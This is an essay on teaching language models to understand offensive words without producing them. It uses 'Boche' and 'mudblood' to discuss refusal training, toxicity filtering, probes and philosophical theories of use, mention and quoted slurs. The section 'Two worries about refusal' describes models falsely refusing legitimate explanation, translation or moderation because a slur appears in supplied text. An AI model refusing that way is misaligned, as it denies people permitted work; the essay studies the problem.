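# Teaching language models to understand offensive language without producing it

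## What is being asked of a language model

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. People use them to answer questions, translate and moderate online discussion. All of these uses involve offensive language, both slurs and profanity. Slurs disparage people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, religion or sexuality, while profanity consists of taboo swear words that need not target any group. Most developers want a model to understand such words but not produce them. However, models learn to understand and produce words through the same training, so it is an open question how far a developer can stop a model from producing offensive words without weakening its understanding of them.

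A French soldier's letter home from 1915 might contain the line "Les Boches ont bombardé le village hier soir" ("The Boches shelled the village last night"). A reader might ask a model what "Boche" means, a translator might ask for the whole letter in English, and a social media moderator might ask whether a post quoting the letter is abusive.

The reader needs more than a one-word definition. Merriam-Webster's *Boche* defines the word as "German" and adds the label "slang, usually disparaging". Without the label, the reader would learn whom the soldier meant but not what he thought of them. A fuller answer would include some history. The word is probably short for *alboche*, a blend of *allemand*, French for "German", and *caboche*, slang for a head. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The meaning of the word "boche"* quotes the French poet André Suarès, who wrote in 1915 that calling the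 Germans barbarians was no longer enough. He wanted a word for a new, educated barbarism, with a square head and glasses, and thought "Boche" described it. He wrote that until Germany made peace, Europe had no Germans left in it, only Boches.

Not everyone at the front wrote with that much venom. The *Boche* entry in Green's Dictionary of Slang quotes a letter of 26 December about Christmas in the trenches, in which a Russian soldier calls out season's greetings in German and "the Boches responded". There the word is close to a routine name for the other side. A good explanation has to report what dictionaries record about the word and also judge how much contempt it carries in the letter being explained. The model can do this while hardly using "Boche" at all, because the reader has already supplied the word.

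The translator's request needs the same knowledge but a different output. Replacing the slur with its neutral counterpart, the ordinary word for the group that a slur targets, gives "The Germans shelled the village" and loses the soldier's contempt. "The Boches shelled the village" keeps the contempt, and is possible because English has borrowed the word. Many slurs have no borrowed form, so a faithful translator has to find an English slur of about the same force. A model doing the job may therefore have to write an offensive word that the user never typed.

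Suppose the moderator's post reads: "My great-grandfather wrote 'Boches' in every letter home, and it makes me wince." To judge it, the model has to recognise the slur and see that the poster is quoting it with regret, not using it against anyone. But its answer can be a single harmless word, such as "acceptable".

Explaining, translating and moderating offensive language all depend on comprehension, which here means recognizing what an expression means, whom it targets, how severe it is and how it is used in context. Researchers can check whether a model gets these things right. The word "comprehension" is used for convenience and doesn't imply a theory of machine minds. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on language technology, warn that verbs like "understand" can suggest a kind of agency that language models do not have. The three tasks differ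 in how easily they allow containment, which means that the model does not reproduce the expression in its output. Containment doesn't hinder moderation and takes very little away from an explanation, but it can spoil a translation.

Developers allow models to handle offensive language for some purposes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models behave, forbids slurs against protected groups but allows references to hateful material in critical, analytical or educational contexts. It also tells models to translate, summarise or classify text that a user has pasted in, even where the result would otherwise break the rules on sensitive content. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little power to do harm from a transformed copy, and it names content moderation among the legitimate purposes. The model may use only what the user supplied,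 and may not add disallowed material or fill in missing parts. A model that followed these rules would answer the reader, the translator and the moderator.

### Kinds of offensive language

"Boche" is a slur because it disparages people for being German. "Mudblood" is also a slur, used by snobbish wizards in the *Harry Potter* novels for witches and wizards with non-magical parents. It is a useful example because its targets are fictional. "Damn", in "the damn train is late again", is profanity. It may offend a listener, but it disparages no group. "Loser" is an insult because it disparages a person for a supposed personal failing, whatever group they belong to.

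Slurring and insulting differ in more than their targets. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language*, to insult people is to cause them offence, which is a state of mind in the hearer. A slur can derogate a group even when none of its members are present and nobody who hears it minds. So the fact that nobody in a conversation is upset does not show that a model's output was harmless.

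Some statements are hateful because of what they claim, even though they contain no offensive words. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, give "Jews are born greedy" as an example of hate speech. A filter built from a list of banned words would wrongly allow that sentence and wrongly block the great-grandchild's post about the letter.

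The boundaries between these kinds shift with context and over time. A swear word can serve as an insult, and friends can trade insults as teasing. Slurs for the same group differ in intensity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some formerly neutral labels have become highly offensive, while targeted groups have reclaimed other words and made them much less offensive. A model therefore needs to learn much more about a word than that it is "bad".

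OpenAI restricts some kinds of offensive language more strictly than others. Neither users nor the businesses building on its models can switch off the rule covering slurs and dehumanising claims about protected groups. Personal abuse is off by default, but a user can ask for it. In one approved example, a self-described short and balding computer science professor requests a roast and gets one. Swearing is the least restricted, and a user can lift the guideline against it just by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

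### How a model learns a word

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words stay whole, while text in other languages tends to break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a twelve-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. A rare or foreign word such as "Boche" may therefore reach the model as pieces that also appear in harmless words, which is one reason a developer cannot simply delete a slur from the vocabulary.

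A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, it gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". Any model that can predict text can also generate it, because a program can pick a token according to these probabilities, add it to the end of the text and predict again.

The probabilities come from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model works through a very large body of text and guesses each token from the ones before it. After each guess, the training program compares the prediction with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, to make that token more likely in future. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity that training tries to make small is

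L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)],

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token after seeing the first.

This sum ties reading and writing together. Take the sentence "The Boches fell back, and the German guns went quiet", and treat "Boches" as a single token for simplicity. One term in the sum asks the model to predict "Boches" after "The". Reducing that term makes the model more likely to write "Boches". In every later term, "Boches" is part of the context. The model will predict "German" better if its weights link Boches with Germans, and reducing that term strengthens the link. Over many sentences, the word appears near mentions of trenches and shells, as "German" does in the same books, and also near expressions of contempt. From such patterns a model can learn both whom the word refers to and the attitude that goes with it.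 The same set of weights stores both. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, describe the standard objective as inherently entangling a model's ability to generate and understand, and they propose a selective loss that changes how training treats the risky tokens.

A language model also answers a moderator's question by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin classify the sentiment of a sentence by giving a model the sentence followed by "The sentiment of the sentence is" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A moderator's question can be answered the same way by comparing "abuse" and "acceptable". The model doesn't have to write the slur, but its answer depends on what it learnt from reading it.

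### Where developers intervene

Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the training text. They commonly run it through a toxicity classifier, a separate and usually much smaller program trained on labelled examples to score how offensive a passage is, often from 0 for harmless to 1 for highly toxic. Data filtering then removes passages that score above a threshold. Similar classifiers also grade the output of finished models and screen posts on websites, so a faulty classifier can affect what a model is trained on, how researchers measure it and what users can publish. The score also does not show why a passage was rated offensive, so an abusive letter and a historian's quotation from it may receive the same score.

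Filtering also removes examples that help a model understand offensive language. If it removes the sentence about the Boches and the German guns, the model loses a lesson in both writing "Boches" and understanding it. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that filtering leaves models poorly prepared for the hostile material that users will give them in practice.

Developers also intervene after pre-training. They first teach the model to follow instructions by training it to predict good replies to sample requests, including some it should decline. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the user asks how to obtain someone's social security number, and the reply apologises, calls this illegal and unethical, and declines. In a further stage, people or other models compare two candidate replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected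 one less so. Jurafsky and Martin note that this feedback also tells a model "what not to say". Refusal training is the part of these stages that teaches a model to decline certain requests.

In the instruction stage, the model learns to predict only the reply, with the request as context. It learns from a refusal that an apology is likely to follow that sort of request. It has to infer what counts as "that sort" from the examples, which may support more than one interpretation.

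### Two worries about refusal

Refusal training might erode a model's understanding of offensive words. It changes weights that also hold what the model has learnt about those words, so making a slur less likely in the output might also blur the model's grasp of its meaning. The reader would then get a vague or wrong explanation of "Boche", and the translator would get a version of the letter that is too hostile or too mild. But refusal training might equally leave the knowledge intact and change only how the model uses it. The two cases can look identical from outside, because a refusal to explain a word doesn't show whether the model could have explained it.

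When a model refuses to answer, researchers can still study it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that its network computes as it reads. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* sets out the steps for a linear probe. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the model and saves the activations h from some layer, without changing the model's weights. The researcher then fits a weight matrix W and a bias b so that Wh + b predicts the labels, for example "abusive" or "not abusive", and tests the probe on sentences it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the information is easy to extract from the activations, but the model may not use it when it replies. A probe could therefore show that a refusing model still separates abuse from ordinary talk, but not that it would explain "Boche" well if it stopped refusing.

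The other worry is that refusal training teaches a model to treat every occurrence of an offensive word as a use of it, so that quoting "Boche" counts as calling someone a Boche. If most of the training requests that contain slurs are hostile, and nearly all of them end in refusal, then the presence of a slur predicts refusal about as well as the user's purpose does, and is much easier to learn. The model would then falsely refuse legitimate work because of words in the material supplied. Gligorić and colleagues study a related confusion in systems that detect hate speech and misinformation. They list people who need to quote others, many of whom omit the quotation marks online: journalists and researchers reporting on hateful content, teachers, parties to legal cases, people testifying about their own lives, and those who answer hateful posts by repeating what they reject.

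A model can have either fault without the other. A model that had become worse at understanding offensive language might fail to help the reader, the translator and the moderator without refusing any of them. A model that treated every occurrence of an offensive word as a use of it might explain "Boche" correctly, including its origins in Parisian slang, and still mark the great-grandchild's post as abuse.

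## Using a word and mentioning it

A moderation model that marks the great-grandchild's post as abuse has mistaken a mention for a use. The poster used "great-grandfather" to refer to a man, but mentioned "Boches" as a word the man wrote in his letters. The difference is easy to recognize here but hard to define.

### Defining use and mention

In "The Boches shelled the village", a soldier uses "Boches" to talk about German troops. In "'Boche' has five letters", a speaker mentions "Boche" to talk about the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) describes problems with two definitions of mention. Defining it as putting a word in quotation marks seems too narrow, because people also seem to mention words without marks, especially aloud. Defining it as using a word to refer to itself makes mention a kind of use and also includes cases that aren't mention. For example,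 in "The first seven words in this sentence contain thirty-two letters", the opening phrase refers to itself, but every word in it is used in the ordinary way.

Wilson (2010), in *Distinguishing Use and Mention in Natural Language*, proposed a working definition for researchers who build language software, which Gligorić and colleagues later adopted. Under this definition, an expression t in a sentence is an instance of mention if t refers to a property of t itself. Wilson's doctoral dissertation, *In search of the use-mention distinction* (2011), revised the definition to count an expression as mentioned if someone produces it to draw attention to a property of that occurrence, or of the expression in general. The property may be its spelling, pronunciation, meaning, connotation or, in a quotation, its original source. So a model that writes "'Boche' is a contemptuous word for a German"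 is mentioning the word, even though the sentence is about what the word means.

The definition covers only words that appear in the same sentence as the comment on them, which leaves out "Disregard the last thing I said". It was also hard to apply. Wilson briefly tried to train annotators to use it, failed, and wrote separate labelling instructions for them. Anyone who wants training examples labelled as use or mention may have the same trouble.

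Wilson's revision added the speaker's purpose in producing a word. Purpose is central to the philosopher Paul Saka's theory, which *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (2024) applies to slurs. For Saka, anyone who utters a word brings several things to a hearer's attention at once, including the word's sound, its grammatical category, the concept it expresses and the things it applies to. Speakers use the word if they intend to refer to the things it applies to, and mention it if they intend to refer to something else associated with it. On these definitions, the words on the page are only evidence of whether a word is being used or mentioned, because the difference depends on what the speaker intends.

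### What quotation does to a word's meaning

On the simplest account of quotation, the quotation marks and everything between them form a single name for the quoted word. The logicians W. V. Quine and Alfred Tarski both described this view, though scholars dispute whether either held it. On this view, the letters inside the marks contribute no more to the name's meaning than "cat" contributes to the meaning of "cattle". The slur "Boche" therefore doesn't occur as a word in "'Boche' has five letters", and its meaning is not part of the sentence's meaning.

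Davidson (1979), in *Quotation*, objected that the name theory makes the link between a quotation and the quoted word an accident of spelling. Quotations would have no more in common than names that begin and end with "a", such as "Atlanta" and "Alabama". Readers would also have to learn each quotation separately, as they learn people's names, but they can understand a quotation containing a symbol they have never seen. Later defenders of the theory reply that some names follow a rule, so a visitor to New York can work out where East 6th Street is without having learned that name first.

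Davidson proposed that quotation marks work like a pointing finger. "'Boche' has five letters" amounts to "Boche. The expression of which this is an occurrence has five letters", with "this" pointing at the word. The displayed word is not part of what the sentence means, just as a fish is not part of the language when an angler holds it up and says "I caught this fish today". As an exception, Davidson allowed that a speaker can also point at words already being used in the sentence, which then "do double duty". Critics have asked why, if quotation marks point, a speaker can never use them to point at something else nearby, such as a penguin.

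Cappelen and Lepore, in *Varieties of Quotation* (1997), kept Davidson's idea that quotation works by pointing but dropped his suggestion that quotations refer to shapes. If Alice says something aloud and a newspaper prints it, her speech and the printed words do not share a shape. Cappelen and Lepore required only that the two be occurrences of the same expression, and left open what makes them so. They also held that a word keeps its meaning inside quotation marks, but that this meaning is "semantically inert", so it contributes nothing to the meaning of the sentence.

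Ten years later they had also dropped the idea that quotation involves pointing. In their 2007 book, as McCullagh (2011) explains in *Critical Notice of Language Turned on Itself*, a quotation contains the thing it stands for. The theory rests on a single rule: "'e'" quotes "e", whatever quotable item replaces e.

Saka's theory leads to a different view of the quoted word's meaning. If uttering a word automatically brings its concept to a competent hearer's mind, quotation marks cannot prevent that, and *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* concludes that quotation does not make meaning inert. The two views are partly about different things, since a quoted word can add nothing to what a sentence states and still remind the reader of what it means. It remains an open question whether this reminder is why quoted slurs can still offend.

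### Hard cases

People often mention a word without quotation marks. A person who says "My name is Donald" is talking about a name, and listeners understand this without the marks. Theorists disagree over how this works. Saka accepts "Cats is a noun" as a grammatical and true sentence. Cappelen and Lepore suggest that the marks may be present but unpronounced, that listeners may supply them, or that the speaker may be talking about language in some way other than quotation. On any of these views, the speaker is talking about the word and therefore mentioning it.

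Missing quotation marks still make a text harder to read. *Notes to Quotation* (Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever, 2023) cites Saka's point that without the marks, telling use from mention is purely a matter of pragmatics, that is, of context and the speaker's purposes. Wilson's example is "The teacher wrote in the greenhouse on the chalkboard", which could mean that the teacher wrote the words "in the greenhouse" on the board or that the teacher was in the greenhouse while writing. Wilson also ran "The word go appears on the screen after five minutes" through a widely used grammar program. The program analyzed the sentence correctly when "go" was in quotation marks, but took "go" for the main verb when the marks were missing.

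In indirect speech, which looks similar, the reporter uses the slur rather than mentioning it. "He said that the Boches had left" can be true even if the man actually said "Allemands". The reporter chose "Boches" and relies on its ordinary meaning to say who left. A listener may still wonder whose word it was. The reporter can avoid this problem by saying "He said that the Germans had left" or by putting the slur in quotation marks.

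Doing the latter produces a mixed quotation: He said the "Boche" had left. Davidson once tried to keep two kinds of quotation mark apart in professional writing, single marks for mentioned words and double marks for odd words still in use. The scheme lasted a couple of years, until sentences like this one made it unworkable. The word "Boche" helps to say who had left, so the reporter is using it. But the marks also tell the reader that this was the man's own word, so the reporter is mentioning it. Cappelen and Lepore's 1997 analysis captures both jobs in one formula:

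∃u [Says(he, u) ∧ SS(u, that) ∧ ST(u, these)]. The Boche had left.

In words, he made an utterance u that said the same thing as *that* (SS) and contained the same words as *these* (ST). "That" refers to the whole sentence "The Boche had left", and "these" refers only to "Boche".

They later changed their minds and held that words in a mixed quotation are only quoted. Part of their evidence came from words such as "our". If a reporter writes that the soldier wanted the enemy out of "our village", the village is the soldier's, but if the reporter were simply using "our", it would be the reporter's. McCullagh notes that denying the words are in use has a drawback, because a quotation must then be able to change its grammatical category to fit the gap in the sentence. The evidence about "our" shows that a reader must interpret the quoted words as the original speaker meant them, but not that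 the words contribute nothing. Without "Boche", nobody reading the report could tell who left. It is still better to say that the words are both used and quoted, and to credit the choice of word, and any contempt in it, to the man quoted.

Quotation marks do not always show whether a speaker is using a word or mentioning it. "Alice said that 'Butcher Bob' is ugly" may report a complaint about a nickname or about a man. Quotation marks also do not guarantee that the quoted person used those exact words. An English writer can report that, for Kant, concepts without intuition "are empty", though Kant wrote *sind leer*.

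Scare quotes may not quote any particular speaker. A historian might write that the "Boche" in the next trench turned out to be a homesick schoolteacher. The historian is using the word to refer to a German soldier, while the marks signal that it is not the word the historian would choose. The philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente calls this "distanced" use, and adds that the marks do not appear to change the conditions under which the sentence is true. Some philosophers treat scare quotes as a form of mixed quotation, which would make the word mentioned as well as used. On either view the word is in use, and the distance may not satisfy a reader who thinks the historian could have written "German".

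A speaker can mock someone by quoting them without a framing sentence. François Recanati's example is a speaker tired of John's complaining: "Stop that John! 'Nobody likes me', 'I am miserable'…" The speaker is imitating John, not claiming to be miserable or unloved. The quoted words don't fill a grammatical slot in any larger sentence, which is a problem for theories that treat quotations as referring phrases. A granddaughter who tells an old soldier "'Filthy Boches, filthy Boches.' Give it a rest, Grandad" is mentioning the slur in the same way. If her remark were typed without the inner quotation marks, the first half would look exactly like abuse, and only the second half would show that she was mocking it.

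In fiction, a character can use a word that the author only mentions. When Draco Malfoy calls Hermione Granger a mudblood, he uses the word, while J. K. Rowling mentions it by presenting it as his, even though she has no earlier utterance to report. When novelists write in a character's voice without quotation marks, the reader has to work out whose word it is. An actor who leaves the script to verbally abuse somebody in the front row is no longer presenting a character's words.

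A dictionary entry is simpler. *use and mention*, a guide on Simon Fraser University's website, says that to define a term is to mention it. A lexicographer who prints "Boche" with the definition "German" and the label "usually disparaging" isn't calling anyone a Boche. A small change of wording can turn mention into use. "A Boche is a German" uses the slur to classify people, while "'Boche' means a German" talks about the word. Encyclopedias often use and mention a word in the same sentence, as in Wilson's example "Color, also spelled colour, is a visual perceptual property", which gives another spelling of the word and describes the thing it names.

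### Does a language model use words?

All of these verdicts assume a speaker who is trying to do something. If a language model isn't trying to do anything, it may not be using words at all, and a developer who worries about a model slurring people would be worrying about something impossible. The argument runs as follows:

1. To use a word is to produce it with the intention of referring to the things it applies to.
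2. To slur people, one must use a slur.
3. A language model has no intention to refer or to communicate. It computes which token is likely to come next.
4. Therefore a language model never uses a slur, and cannot slur anyone.

The argument would also rule out mention, which a developer would not want, because Saka's definitions require an intention for mention as well as for use. A model without intentions would neither use "Boche" when it produced abuse nor mention the word when it explained it. The definitions would then no longer distinguish the abuse from the explanation, though readers can plainly see a difference.

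Reference may not require the right intention. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) draw on a philosophical tradition that holds that a word's reference depends not only on what is in the speaker's head but also on the word's history and the community that uses it. A person who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because the name has come down through a chain of earlier speakers. Models learn from text written by people whose words were connected to the world in this way, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the models' words to refer. If they are right, "Boche" in a model's output can refer to Germans whether or not the model intends anything. That would remove one obstacle to saying that models use words, but referring to people is not the same as disparaging them.

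Many theorists of slurs think that disparagement does not depend on the speaker's intentions. A traveller who picked up "Boche" in the trenches and sincerely took it for the normal French word for Germans would still offend by saying it. This example is of limited help with language models, because the traveller lacks contempt but still intends to refer to Germans, and the argument denies that a model intends even that. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* argues that the wrong of slurring lies in the attempt to refer to people with the word. On that view, something with no referential intentions could upset people with a slur but could not wrong them by slurring them.

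Whether any states inside a language model play the role of intentions is disputed. The fact that a model computes the next token doesn't show that it lacks intentions, because this only describes its mechanism, and a description of neurons firing wouldn't show that people lack them either.

Work on assertion gives the sceptic more support. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI Assertion*, argue that an entity can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and those it deals with can sanction it for getting things wrong. They think that a model fresh from pre-training fails the first test, and that one trained further for accuracy may pass it but still fails the second. But a model that cannot assert things might still slur people, because slurring does not require assertion. The question "Have the Boches gone?" disparages Germans without asserting anything. Butlin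 and Viebahn also point out that people can make assertions by proxy through an AI system. Similarly, someone who has a model write abuse and then posts it has slurred people, whether or not the model has.

Developers can decide how to treat most outputs without resolving any of this. They can imagine that a person had written the same text in the same place, and call it a use if that person would be using the word. Readers have to interpret the output in much the same way. This test doesn't settle whether the model itself does wrong, which matters for blame but not for classifying the text.

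### Four meanings of "not producing" a word

Telling a model not to produce slurs could mean that it should never write them, whether it is using them or only mentioning them. This is containment in the strict sense. Its scope also depends on whether the ban applies to a word or a spelling. Cappelen and Lepore's later theory separates words from the signs that express them, so "red" is one word in English and a different one in Norwegian. A program that blocks a string of letters blocks every word with that spelling.

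The instruction could instead mean that the model should never use the word but may quote it, define it and trace its history. Somebody would still have to decide how to treat mixed quotation, scare quotes and dialogue, since a rule against use doesn't settle those cases.

Not producing offensive language could also mean that the model should never introduce an offensive word unasked. This rule depends on who introduced the word rather than what the model does with it, so on its own it allows abuse that a user has requested.

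Finally, it could mean that the model should never endorse the attitude the word expresses. Under this rule, the model could write a villain who uses a slur, but it could not express contempt for Germans, even in polite words. The four rules give different answers even for simple outputs.

| Output | Never write it | Never use it | Never introduce it unasked | Never endorse what it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
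| An explanation of "Boche", repeating the word from the user's letter | forbids | permits | permits | permits |
| A list of other slurs, added to that explanation without a request | forbids | permits | forbids | permits |
| A requested sentence about how kind the "Boche" next door is, in scare quotes | forbids | forbids | permits | permits |
| Requested abuse that calls Germans "Boches" | forbids | forbids | permits | forbids |
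| "Germans are barbarians", with no slur | permits | permits | permits | forbids |

Only the rule against writing the word is easy to check automatically, because a program can search the output for its spelling. Someone has to interpret the text to check for use or endorsement, and they need the rest of the conversation to check whether the model introduced the word unasked.

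## Why a slur can offend even inside quotation marks

People sometimes take offence at a slur that a speaker has only quoted. This matters for a rule that lets a model quote "Boche" but never use it, because the rule depends on quotation removing most of what is wrong with the word. Philosophers disagree about why quoted slurs offend, and they have used the question to test rival theories of what makes slurs offensive. Most of these are content theories, which hold that a slur offends because of something it means or conveys. Content theories seem to imply that a quoted slur should be harmless, because a person who quotes a word isn't applying its meaning to anybody.

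### The argument from quotation

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore turned that prediction into an objection to content theories in *Slurring Words* (2013). Lepore had already argued, with Cappelen, that a word's meaning is inert inside quotation marks. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Quotation makes a word's meaning inert.
2. A quoted slur can still offend.
3. If a slur offended because of its meaning, it would stop offending once its meaning was inert.
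4. Therefore a slur does not offend because of its meaning.

In at least one sense, quotation does stop a word's meaning from having its usual effect. In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, a summary of their book *Inflammatory Language*, Stojnić and Lepore (2025) point out that a teacher who explains the French "vous" isn't addressing anyone politely, and that explaining "ouch" doesn't express pain. Since these examples involve politeness and feeling, the objection also applies to theorists who think that a slur expresses an attitude instead of stating something.

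But a quoted word can remind a listener of its meaning, as Saka's theory implies. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* discusses a reply based on the sentence "'Aristotle' is the English version of a Greek name", which makes people think of the philosopher. Similarly, "'Mudblood' has eight letters" could hurt Hermione Granger by reminding her that some wizards think her blood is dirty. The slur would then offend because of its meaning, even though the sentence isn't about her. If this is right, an inert meaning can still offend, and the third premise is false.

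In Wisconsin, a school district with a zero-tolerance policy on racial slurs fired a Black security guard who had told a student not to call him the n-word, then rehired him after a petition. The case shows how strictly an institution can treat a quoted slur, but not that the guard's words offended anybody. Research on taboo words, which include swear words as well as slurs, gives more direct evidence. People presented with these words become highly aroused, with a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure. Arousal isn't the same as offence, but it shows that a word can affect people even when nobody is aiming it at them.

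Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi studied reported slurs empirically in *How bad is it to report a slur?* (2019), which philosophers have cited in support of different conclusions. Stojnić and Lepore list it as evidence that slurs still offend when quoted, while *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* lists it among works that question whether a slur keeps its force in all or most kinds of quotation. Both readings can be right if reporting a slur weakens the offence without removing it. Anderson and Lepore's argument requires only that some quoted slurs offend. But if quoting a slur generally makes it less offensive, they also have to explain why, since the word is the same whether it is quoted or used.

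When someone quotes a slur aloud, part of the offence may come from uncertainty about whether the word is the speaker's own. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, imagines a prosecutor who removes that doubt by apologising in advance, explaining why the court needs the exact words, and quoting what Draco said before he attacked Hermione. The slur might still cause painful feelings, but Antony thinks they would differ in kind from those caused by a hateful use.

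Another weakness of the argument is that it depends on a slur having only one source of offence. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, argues that several mechanisms can work together. A slur's meaning might explain how speakers disparage people, while the stereotypes it activates, a history of oppression and broken taboos explain why listeners also take offence at quotations. The argument would then show only that meaning isn't the whole explanation. However, a theory is hard to refute if theorists can always add another mechanism, so each mechanism needs independent support. Jeshion accepts that adding them at will would be illegitimate.

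### Disparaging people and offending them

Jeshion also separates disparaging people from offending them. In Jeshion's example, two homophobic friends meet a man they believe to be gay, and one of them calls him a slur. The man barely understands English, has never heard the word and will never meet anyone else who has associations with it. The speaker causes no offence and has no prospect of causing any, but Jeshion thinks he has obviously disparaged the man. In Hom's (2025) reverse example, from *Inflammatory Content*, calling someone "bald" can offend without disparaging in the way a slur does.

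"Boche" suggests the same separation. Few English readers now feel much when they see the word, but the soldier's letter still expresses whatever contempt he put into it.

Hom thinks that critics of content theories demand the wrong explanation. In his view, a theory of what slurs mean has to explain how speakers disparage people with them. Why listeners take offence is partly a matter for psychology and sociology, as it is when somebody takes offence at bad table manners. But a content theory that relies on this defence no longer explains why quoted slurs offend.

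*How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* distinguishes two kinds of offence. Affective offence is an emotional and bodily reaction, while moral offence is what people can reasonably take at wrongful conduct. Before the Freedom Rides of 1961, in which civil rights activists tested the desegregation of bus terminals in the American South, organisers subjected volunteers to slurs to train them to stay non-violent. The words could cause distress, but the volunteers had no reason to think their trainers were wronging them. Conversely, people can take moral offence at a white supremacist rally they neither saw nor heard.

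On this division, "'Mudblood' has eight letters" may cause affective offence but gives no ground for moral offence, because nobody has called anyone a mudblood. When a witness repeats a defendant's slur in court, moral offence is reasonable but should be directed at the defendant. The witness could provoke the same moral offence by saying "he called her a slur", so the paper's explanation of how quoted slurs can cause moral offence explains less than it seems to. Quoting the word mainly adds affective offence. A speaker can also do wrong by quoting carelessly, without trying to disparage the listeners. For example, a teacher who repeats a slur to students whom that word has badly harmed shows a lack of concern for them.

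### What a slur might mean

Hom's account makes disparagement part of what a sentence literally states. *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech* (Popa-Wyatt, 2020), a guide to the literature, summarises the version Hom developed with Robert May. On this version, calling Hermione a "mudblood" means that she ought to be the target of negative moral evaluation because she is "muggle-born", the neutral counterpart of the slur. Nobody deserves that, so "mudblood" applies to no one, just as "unicorn" applies to nothing.

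Hom finds support in a remark by James Baldwin, who said in a 1963 interview that he was not the n-word but a man. If the slur had the same meaning as its neutral counterpart, Baldwin would have been denying that he was Black. On Hom's account, he was saying something true. Other philosophers reply that Baldwin was rejecting the word, as someone who says "I'm not cold, I'm freezing" rejects "cold" as too weak. Hom answers that this reading doesn't work everywhere. Someone who objects to schools that treat muggle-borns as mudbloods is objecting to the treatment, whatever words the schools use. But Hom's account is awkward for ordinary reports, because it implies that "The Boches shelled the village" would not be true even if German troops had shelled it and a soldier's family learned this from reading that sentence in his letter.

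Hom argues that a slur can offend even when negated, as in "Hermione is not a mudblood", because to understand the sentence a listener has to sort people into mudbloods and others, and so think for a moment as a bigot does. The speaker also seems to endorse this way of sorting people. Understanding "'Mudblood' has eight letters" requires no such sorting, so for cases like this Hom adds what he calls linguistic ventriloquism, in which a speaker uses a technically innocent sentence as cover for evoking the slur's content. Bigotry is common enough that listeners may suspect even an honest speaker of doing this. If Hom is right, the offence should be weaker when a speaker has an obvious reason to quote the word.

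Stojnić and Lepore raise a problem for every theory that makes negative judgement part of a slur's meaning. No sensible person says that a holiday lasted two weeks but not a fortnight, because the two terms mean the same thing. But "Hermione is a mudblood, but she ought not to be judged badly for being muggle-born" seems to them consistent, though still offensive. They conclude that negative judgement isn't part of the word's meaning. Proposing a more specific negative meaning doesn't help, because a speaker can deny that too, and a vaguer one can't explain why slurs for the same group differ in severity. Dictionaries have the same problem. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines nearly every slur in the same way, by naming the group and adding that the word is offensive.

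Hom replies that speakers can use a word competently without knowing everything about its meaning, as people used "water" long before they knew its chemistry. Antony gives real examples of such ignorance. A neighbour in North Carolina used a common expression for haggling and noticed only after saying it that it came from a name for Jewish people. At a summer camp, white children shouted the n-word at Antony, who is white, apparently because they had taken it for a general insult. Hom's reply fits these cases, but it makes the effects of quotation harder to explain, because a meaning that listeners don't know can't be what upsets them when somebody quotes the word.

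Other content theorists treat the contempt as a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted. Both "John has stopped smoking" and "John hasn't stopped smoking" presuppose that he used to smoke. If "mudblood" presupposes that muggle-borns are despicable, "Hermione is not a mudblood" will still insult them. However, some sentences cancel presuppositions, but a slur in them still offends. "If John used to smoke, then he has stopped" doesn't presuppose that he smoked, yet Stojnić and Lepore observe that "If muggle-borns are inferior, then Hermione is a mudblood" is still offensive.

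A slur might instead work like "but". "John is tall but fast" says that John is tall and fast, and "but" signals a contrast between the two. Philosophers call such a signal a conventional implicature. On this theory, "Boche" refers to a German and signals contempt. The signal can survive negation and conditionals, which is an advantage over the presupposition theory. But a speaker who says "tall but fast" and then denies any contrast sounds confused, whereas Stojnić and Lepore find "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods" coherent.

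On Jeshion's theory, a slur refers to the same people as its neutral counterpart but also expresses contempt for them and presents their group membership as what they fundamentally are. Contempt means looking down on people. It doesn't require any particular feeling at the time and is compatible with admiring their cooking or their intelligence, so a bigot can praise a group while slurring it. But when a speaker uses a slur as a weapon and then professes wholehearted love for the group, this sounds to Jeshion like a ludicrous attempt to escape blame. Jeshion tests the sentences with real slurs, warning that invented ones make such judgements less reliable. Stojnić and Lepore's published examples use the invented slur "mudblood", although they invite readers to try slurs they know.

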